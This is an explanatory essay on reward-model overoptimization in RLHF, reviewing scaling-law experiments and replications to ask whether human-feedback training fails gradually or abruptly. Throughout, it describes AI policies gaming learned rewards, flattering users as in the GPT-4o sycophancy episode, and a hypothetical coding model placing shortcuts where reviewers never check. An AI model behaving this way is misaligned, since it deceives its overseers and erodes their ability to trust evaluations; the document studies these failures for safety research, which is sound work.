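# Reward-model overoptimization curves as evidence on gradual versus abrupt divergence

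## Reward models, optimization pressure and the argument from smooth curves

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in training AI systems on human feedback. Developers usually cannot write down a formula for what makes one answer better than another, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with it. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. Experiments since 2022 have found that, on average, answer quality rises and falls along a smooth curve. Some people find this reassuring, because a gradual failure leaves time to correct it. Others expect human feedback to work well until models can predict their raters' mistakes, and then to fail quickly. How strongly the curves support either view depends on what the experiments measured.

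### From comparisons to a reward

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. This can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than any person could score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this problem in simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

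To turn choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict who wins. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

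*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, then optimized a policy (the model that writes the responses) against that reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chat model, and the RLHF Book discusses it alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

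A developer can optimize a policy against a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters.

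Optimization raises the proxy reward, which is the score from the learned reward model. To test how far this can go, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different amounts of optimization and asked people to judge the summaries they produced. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

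Tracing that curve in detail takes many human judgments. To avoid the expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label the comparisons on which they trained smaller reward models. The gold reward is the score from whatever an experiment treats as the truth, and overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls.

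Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets better at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite measure the right thing. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models seldom fail by collapsing outright and instead learn to look good under evaluation.

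### Measuring how hard a policy has been pushed

The horizontal axis of these curves is usually KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of giving response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the optimized policy's, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y) \, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that has not changed has a KL of zero.

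*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case in which a policy can give only three responses to a prompt. Two are ordinary, each with probability 49%, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its proxy reward. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst response scores highest. It is an exploit, meaning a response with a high proxy reward and low true quality. Best-of-n picks it whenever it appears among the n samples.

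| Responses sampled (n) | Chance of the exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 |

At n = 4, selection mostly weeds out the mediocre response, and quality rises. By n = 20, the exploit is selected often enough to cancel that gain. If the starting policy gives a response with probability p, a policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the starting policy. For the exploit, p is 0.02, so the divergence is 3.9 nats.

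For best-of-n, researchers usually estimate KL with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n rather than computing it from the probabilities. The formula gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. It can overestimate KL when a prompt has few possible responses. In the last row of the table, it would give 3.6 nats, while the true figure is 3.1. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the true KL never exceeds 0.69 nats but the formula's value grows without limit.

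KL is also used to limit optimization. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the policy had drifted, partly to keep its responses varied and partly to keep them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a fixed KL budget as the consensus recipe against overoptimization and treats the size of that budget as the measure of optimization pressure.

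KL divergence is a rough measure of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL alone is not enough to compare the two methods. They also point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. In the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao said they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

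### Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The language-model examples here partly follow Gao and colleagues.

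- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The top-scoring summary out of a thousand is partly good and partly lucky.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers were better throughout the training data, so the reward model prefers ten pages to one good paragraph.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together without the one producing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model credits length, and padding an answer then raises its score without informing anyone.
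- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own manipulates the measure. A coding model works out which cases its reviewers never check and puts its shortcuts there.

The different types of Goodhart effect produce different curves. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that gold reward then keeps rising with proxy reward, only more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot explain a downturn. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, gold reward rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. They attribute the downturn in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models capable of it.

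### Pressure and capability

People often confuse optimization pressure with capability. Optimization pressure is how hard a developer pushes a given policy toward high proxy reward, through a larger n in best-of-n sampling, longer training or a looser KL penalty. Capability is what the policy can do before that optimization starts. A new generation of models is more capable even if developers apply no more optimization pressure than they did to the last one.

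KL measures only optimization pressure, and it compares each policy with its own starting point, so a weak model and a strong one both begin at zero. But the effect of a given amount of pressure can depend on the model's capability. Suppose an exploit requires a subtle and persuasive false argument that a weak model would produce once in a trillion samples. By the rule above, producing it every time would require 27.6 nats, far more than the 10 or so that best-of-60,000 reaches. If a stronger model produces the same argument once in fifty samples, only 3.9 nats are needed, and a hundred sampled responses will usually include it. These numbers are invented, and a stronger model may equally well produce more good answers for the reward model to pick, but the example shows that a curve measured on one model may not hold for another. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the policy separately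 from the pressure, though they tried only two sizes.

### Why it matters whether the fall is gradual

Divergence is gradual if true quality falls in small steps that measurements can detect before much is lost. It is abrupt if a small increase in optimization pressure or capability causes a large loss of true quality, with little warning in earlier measurements.

Whether divergence is gradual or abrupt matters most to people who hope to correct failures between one model and the next. Most engineering works this way, with people building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and building again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argued that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI, and that the dangerous cases are the ones in which it breaks. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly locates the danger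 in having to succeed on the "first critical try", and does not call alignment impossible for people who have a century and unlimited attempts. Gradual divergence would give a warning before that try, but abrupt divergence might not.

Gradual divergence is of little use if nobody can see it. Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the product slowly gets worse. Wentworth thinks RLHF likewise selects for whatever problems raters overlook.

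An intermediate case occurred in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28, so the feedback loop worked within three days, but only after release. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that the benchmarks had looked good beforehand and test users had preferred the new version. The main warning came from expert testers who thought the model felt off.

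### The argument from smooth curves

The hopeful reading of the curves depends on more than the curves themselves. The inference below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

1. Gold reward falls smoothly as optimization pressure grows.
2. No sudden fall lies beyond the range of pressure that experiments have measured.
3. Growing capability acts on true quality in the same way as growing pressure.
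4. The gold reward captures the errors that matter.

Therefore, as models improve, human feedback will fail gradually, and developers will have time to correct it.

The experiments directly measure only premise 1, and premise 2 extrapolates from it. The argument needs premise 3 because the worry is about future models, which will be more capable as well as under more optimization pressure. Without it, the curves only describe what happens when more pressure is applied to today's models. The argument needs premise 4 because the gold reward in most of these experiments comes from another reward model, which cannot reveal a mistake it shares with the people whose judgments trained it.

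Gao and colleagues do not make the full argument. They write that adversarial Goodhart may come with "phase changes that break the trends", which bears on premises 2 and 3. They also say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want, which counts against premise 4. Their example of this mismatch is a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

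The rival claim is that true quality drops sharply once a model can predict its raters' judgments, including their mistakes, because it can then get high ratings by exploiting those mistakes. Below that threshold, ratings and quality improve together, so measurements on weaker models give little warning of the drop.

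## The curves measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The evidence that gold reward falls smoothly goes back to experiments that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran at OpenAI in 2022. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and later researchers have changed most parts of the setup. But they still fit the two formulas from the original experiments, and how reassuring the curves are depends a good deal on what those formulas assume.

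### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues used the setting OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Their policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human-written example answers. The gold reward model, which stood in for human raters, had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project.

Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

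These comparisons were more consistent than human ones, because the response with the higher gold score always won, even if the scores were almost equal, whereas human raters often disagree about close cases. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than guessing and did not follow the trend. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that responses score one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

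For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They left out the KL penalty except in the runs that tested it, and mostly kept PPO's default settings, so other settings might change the trends.

Best-of-n needs many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains how to avoid repeating the whole procedure for every n. The method is to draw one large pool of responses, rank them by proxy reward, and calculate how often each response would rank first in a random subset of size n. The same pool also gives an estimate for every smaller n. Best-of-n still applies only a small amount of optimization, because its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall,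 and best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same KL.

### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gold reward $R$ then follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

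The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains wear off.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. ($\alpha/2\beta$ is the peak's location, though one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum gold score.) Gold reward returns to the starting policy's level when $\alpha - \beta d = 0$, at $d = \alpha/\beta$. This is twice the peak's $d$, and so four times its KL.

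For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At that point the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$, so the peak height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gold reward returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak and KL is about 7.4 times its value there.

We can see what the formulas imply by setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning. These values are invented to keep the calculation easy, but the reinforcement learning curve does stretch over roughly ten times as much KL as the best-of-n curve, which matches Lambert's reading of the measured curves.

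| KL relative to the peak | n needed | KL, best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | KL, reinforcement learning | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 150 | 4 | 1.00 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 2× | 8,100 | 8 | 0.83 | 109 | 1.37 |
| 4× | 24 million | 16 | 0 | 218 | 0.91 |
| 7.4× | 19 trillion | 30 | −1.95 | 403 | 0 |

The KL values and peak heights depend on the invented coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the shape of each curve relative to its peak does not. If $u$ is $d$ divided by its value at the peak, gold reward as a share of its peak is $2u - u^2$ for best-of-n and $u(1 - \log u)$ for reinforcement learning. A developer who goes to twice the KL at the peak therefore loses 17% of the peak gold reward with best-of-n and 8% with reinforcement learning.

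That mistake does little harm, which is what someone hoping for gradual failure would want. But the broad peak is built into the formulas, so anyone who fits them will find one. The evidence for gradual failure therefore has to come from how well the formulas match the data, especially data that wasn't used to choose them. The damage also doesn't stay mild, because in both formulas gold reward eventually falls without limit.

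### How well the formulas predicted new data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

This is good evidence because they committed to the formula before collecting the new data, and gold reward can change a lot over the new range. With the invented coefficients above, gold reward would be 0.95 at n = 1,000, barely past its peak, and 0.66 at n = 60,000. If the formula merely described the hump, there would be no particular reason to expect it to get the descent right. But the extrapolation is shorter than the sample counts suggest, since sixty times as many samples increases $d$ by only 30%, from about 2.4 to about 3.2.

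The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data, although they then fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked the extrapolation against the rest. The formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. A power law in $d$ also makes the slope finite, but it needs a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

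Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a good formula for the gold reward but none for the proxy reward. For best-of-n, the proxy reward is almost linear in $d$, but a straight line fitted badly because the real curve bends slightly. The formulas used for the gold reward, with a much smaller $\beta$, gave predictions that were consistently too low at high KL. This makes the curves harder to use as a warning system, because developers see the proxy reward throughout training, while the gold reward stands for something they can learn only by paying for new human judgments.

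The two optimization methods are easier to compare by proxy reward than by KL. Their gold curves look similar when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reaches a higher gold peak.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Optimization against a larger reward model can go further before the gold reward starts to fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changes and $\beta$ shrinks as the reward model grows. Gao and colleagues used these trends to predict the peak gold reward for reward models of different sizes.

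Gao, Schulman and Hilton connect the coefficients to Goodhart's law. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with $d$, so they interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the loss from selecting on noise. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its decline as a steady gain in robustness.

A small change in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. In the invented reinforcement learning example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold reward and moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. This sensitivity makes better reward models look very worthwhile, but it also means a developer who misjudges $\beta$ by a quarter could be badly wrong about where the peak lies.

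Some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from the method. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, and both used the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model labeled the proxies' training data, so a proxy that is more similar to it may also learn its mistakes, which the experiment counts as correct. Gao and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

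They also suspected that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons might be enough to predict its robustness, whether a low loss came from a larger model or from more data. Their results weakly supported this, but more recent evidence counts against it as a general rule. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges in place of ordinary reward models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold reward in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model answers immediately too, so the reversal may be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. It does show that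 accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor predictor of results under optimization.

The amount of training data also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655, so adding new comparisons helped far more than repeating old ones. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger ones did not reach the threshold much sooner, a result that Gao and colleagues say contradicted some of OpenAI's internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup.

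The experiment that produced the smooth curves also found something like a threshold in how reward models respond to data. This threshold concerns the start of learning rather than the failure of a policy, so it is not direct evidence about whether gold reward can collapse, but it does illustrate that smoothness in one variable does not guarantee smoothness in another.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple law for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues studied this again using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold reward grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raises the peak slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 99.2% of the variation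 and $\log M$ explains 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain, but linear growth explains only 57%. One smooth formula fits the whole range from 600 comparisons up, so a threshold near 2,000 may not appear in every setup.

### KL penalties and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little to prevent overoptimization. At any given KL distance from the initial policy, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner, so it affected gold reward much as ending training early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

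Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this result might be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO already keeps each new policy close to a recent one, and this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Later work suggests that the way developers restrain a policy does matter. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), KL penalties of various strengths produced a reliable rise in gold reward only close to the starting policy. A method that instead kept the policy to the kinds of responses the reward model had seen in training avoided overoptimization at much larger KL. This makes sense if overoptimization comes from unfamiliar responses, since the distance a policy has moved doesn't determine how many of them it produces. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward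 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the KL penalty during training worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically resetting the reference policy, from which the penalty measures drift, worked better still.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without one, including runs that used rule-based rewards to improve reasoning. It also makes the more basic objection that a penalty leaves the faulty proxy in place and only confines the search to a smaller region. But rule-based rewards have different weaknesses from learned ones, so the runs that used them don't show that a policy can safely move arbitrarily far from its starting point when optimized against a learned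 reward model.

The other remedy is to stop from time to time, collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, and train a new reward model. This matters more for the hopeful argument, because it is the correction loop that gradual failure is supposed to leave time for. Suppose developers split a run that covers a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and the distances simply add up, the formula gives

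$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from the fresh comparisons. In the invented reinforcement learning example, a single run to the zero crossing ends with a gold reward of zero, while covering the same distance in two rounds gives about 2.8, nearly twice the highest gold reward a single run could reach.

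That is a large gain from one round of new data, but it is calculated, not measured. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and they note that the formula must break down for large $k$, when each round becomes very short. New comparisons also do not change the $\alpha$ term, so any loss from noise in the reward model remains. The calculation also assumes that the judges recognize the new policy's failures, which is true by definition in this experiment because the gold model defines the true score.

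### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues mostly varied the reward model or the optimization pressure. Their evidence on capability comes from a short comparison between policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which they optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although one might expect the larger policy to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner and so peak at a lower KL. As a possible explanation, Gao and colleagues suggest that RLHF can be seen as updating the starting policy in light of the reward, as Bayesian inference updates a prior, and that a larger policy may begin with a better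 model of how people write good answers.

Taken at face value, this result is more favorable than the hopeful argument requires. Under Premise 3, growing capability acts on true quality in the same way as growing pressure, but here a fivefold increase in policy size caused no extra overoptimization. However, two sizes are too few to distinguish a flat relationship from a slow trend, or from one that is flat up to 6 billion parameters and then turns sharply. Both policies were also GPT-3 models with the same kind of training, and both were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that there may be trends they did not see.

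Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge reasoned before answering, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest and earliest, at about step 130. When the judge answered immediately, larger policies did better, and the largest was still close to its best when training ended.

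These results don't flatly contradict the earlier one, because they are reported in training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL. A larger policy might peak after fewer steps because its KL grows faster. But in the 2022 experiment the 6-billion-parameter policy had reached a lower KL than the smaller policy after the same number of steps, so if both peaked at the same KL, the larger one must have peaked later in training. In the newer experiments, larger policies peaked earlier under one kind of judge but not under the other. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not identify the cause. At the least, the finding that policy size makes no difference does not carry over to every setup.

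### Limits of the fitted curves

A smooth, two-coefficient formula cannot represent a jump. If gold reward had dropped suddenly between 0 and 10 nats, the best-of-n curve would have fit the points poorly, passing above some and below others. The fit looked good, so there was probably no large jump in average gold reward over that range, at least for these models. The formula gives no such evidence beyond 10 nats. Extending the curve further assumes that there is no jump there, which is what premise 2 is supposed to establish.

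The good fit is also to averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt, gold reward can rise and fall irregularly as n increases. The main results all come from one set of prompts and one family of models, although Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves for WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser.

The horizontal axis also has a problem, because Gao and colleagues used the standard formula for best-of-n KL. Beirami and colleagues later proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when n times the starting policy's probability of giving the chosen response is far below 1, but it can overstate KL by any amount when that product is far above 1. This is rarely a problem for long answers, since any particular one is very unlikely, but it is a problem for short factual answers.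 For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at n = 20.

With n as high as 60,000, some of the instructions in the 2022 experiment probably had answers short enough for the KL formula to overstate the distance. The successful prediction still holds, because it also works as a prediction about n, and the gold reward at each n does not depend on how KL is calculated. But the true distances at the far end of the best-of-n curves are probably shorter than the plotted ones. Beirami and colleagues treat this as good news, since it means that best-of-n achieves its gains with less drift than people had thought. It also means that gold reward falls by the same amount over fewer nats, so the decline is probably somewhat steeper than the published curves show.

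## What later experiments reproduced and what they did not

Since 2022, researchers have repeated the experiment with noisier labels, other families of models, and training methods that use no separate reward model. Others have plotted similar curves using human judges. True quality rose and then fell in most of these settings, but not all. Researchers have tested the two formulas far less often, and individual runs are much less regular than the averages. This matters to developers because they usually train one policy against one reward model, so their result depends on a single run.

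### Human judges

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar curve using human labelers, two years before Gao and colleagues replaced labelers with a gold model. As they weakened the KL penalty to optimize harder against the reward model, labelers' preference for the summaries rose and then fell. One policy reached a KL of 250. The reward model was an early version that they later replaced, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where a good reward model's peak would lie.

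Human preference also rose and then fell when Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to maximize ROUGE, an older metric that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. So the pattern does not depend on the proxy being a neural network. With ROUGE, preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of their reward models.

Their tests also revealed a weakness that a policy could exploit. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the edited and original versions. When the edit shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Training against that reward model can therefore push a policy toward longer summaries even where people would prefer shorter ones.

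Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human feedback with simulated feedback. They optimized a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model separately on feedback from 16 crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. The simulated annotators were prompted language models, with some of their labels flipped at random. The same kind of annotator that gave the feedback then judged how often the optimized model beat an older OpenAI model.

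| Source of feedback | How often a new label disagrees with the majority of three | Did the win rate rise and then fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| Simulated annotators with added noise | 43% | Yes |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 10% | No |

GPT-4 was a misleading substitute for people in studying overoptimization, even though it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than the noisy pool of simulated annotators did. With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, and more optimization always seemed to help. When people provided the feedback and judged the results, PPO won 55% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 51%. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit sooner. When they removed parts of the simulation one at a time, the decline from overoptimization was strongest with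 both label noise and the full pool of annotators, although it also seemed to appear with label noise alone.

The gold model behind Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves labeled every pair with perfect consistency. If noisy labels make the decline start earlier, developers who use human raters may reach the peak earlier than those curves suggest. In the human experiment, best-of-16 did as well as best-of-1,024, so about four extra nats of optimization brought no improvement.

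*AlpacaFarm* also shows that gains under a simulated judge may not carry over to people. PPO raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when simulated annotators both trained and evaluated the policy. When crowdworkers judged the best policy from that simulation, it won 43% of comparisons, no better than the 44% it won before training. A policy trained on GPT-4's more consistent labels won 50%. Human evaluation is also imperfect, since the people who evaluate a policy may share the mistakes of those who trained it.

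### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

A response has a high implicit reward if the policy has become more likely to give it than the starting policy was. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy drift further. (This $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses, unlike the $\beta$ that Gao and colleagues fitted to their curves.)

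Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy drifted further. Runs with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

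The size of the decline varied a good deal. The 1-billion-parameter model started to get worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model from another family on conversations.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by showing that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose the data contains two comparisons of the same two responses, with A winning once and B winning once, and the starting policy gives both equally often. The DPO loss depends only on how likely A is relative to B, so it is lowest whenever they are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and gives a response C, which nobody has rated, the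 other 98%. In a small artificial environment, they found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the training data.

The hump may have another cause. People labeled the training comparisons, but GPT-4 did the evaluation. If GPT-4's preferences differ somewhat from theirs, a policy that learned human preferences too well could also score lower. The experiment cannot separate this effect from ordinary overoptimization.

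### Noisy labels and ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stayed closest to the original design. They used public models instead of OpenAI's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They ran the experiment once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters.

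A later study found the same trends as the 2022 curves when it varied the size of the proxy reward model or the amount of data. For best-of-n, however, the decline was hard to see without label noise. The study was limited to 12,500 samples per prompt, or about 8.4 nats, compared with 60,000 in the original. A decline might therefore have appeared just beyond that range, a possibility that any experiment finding no decline leaves open.

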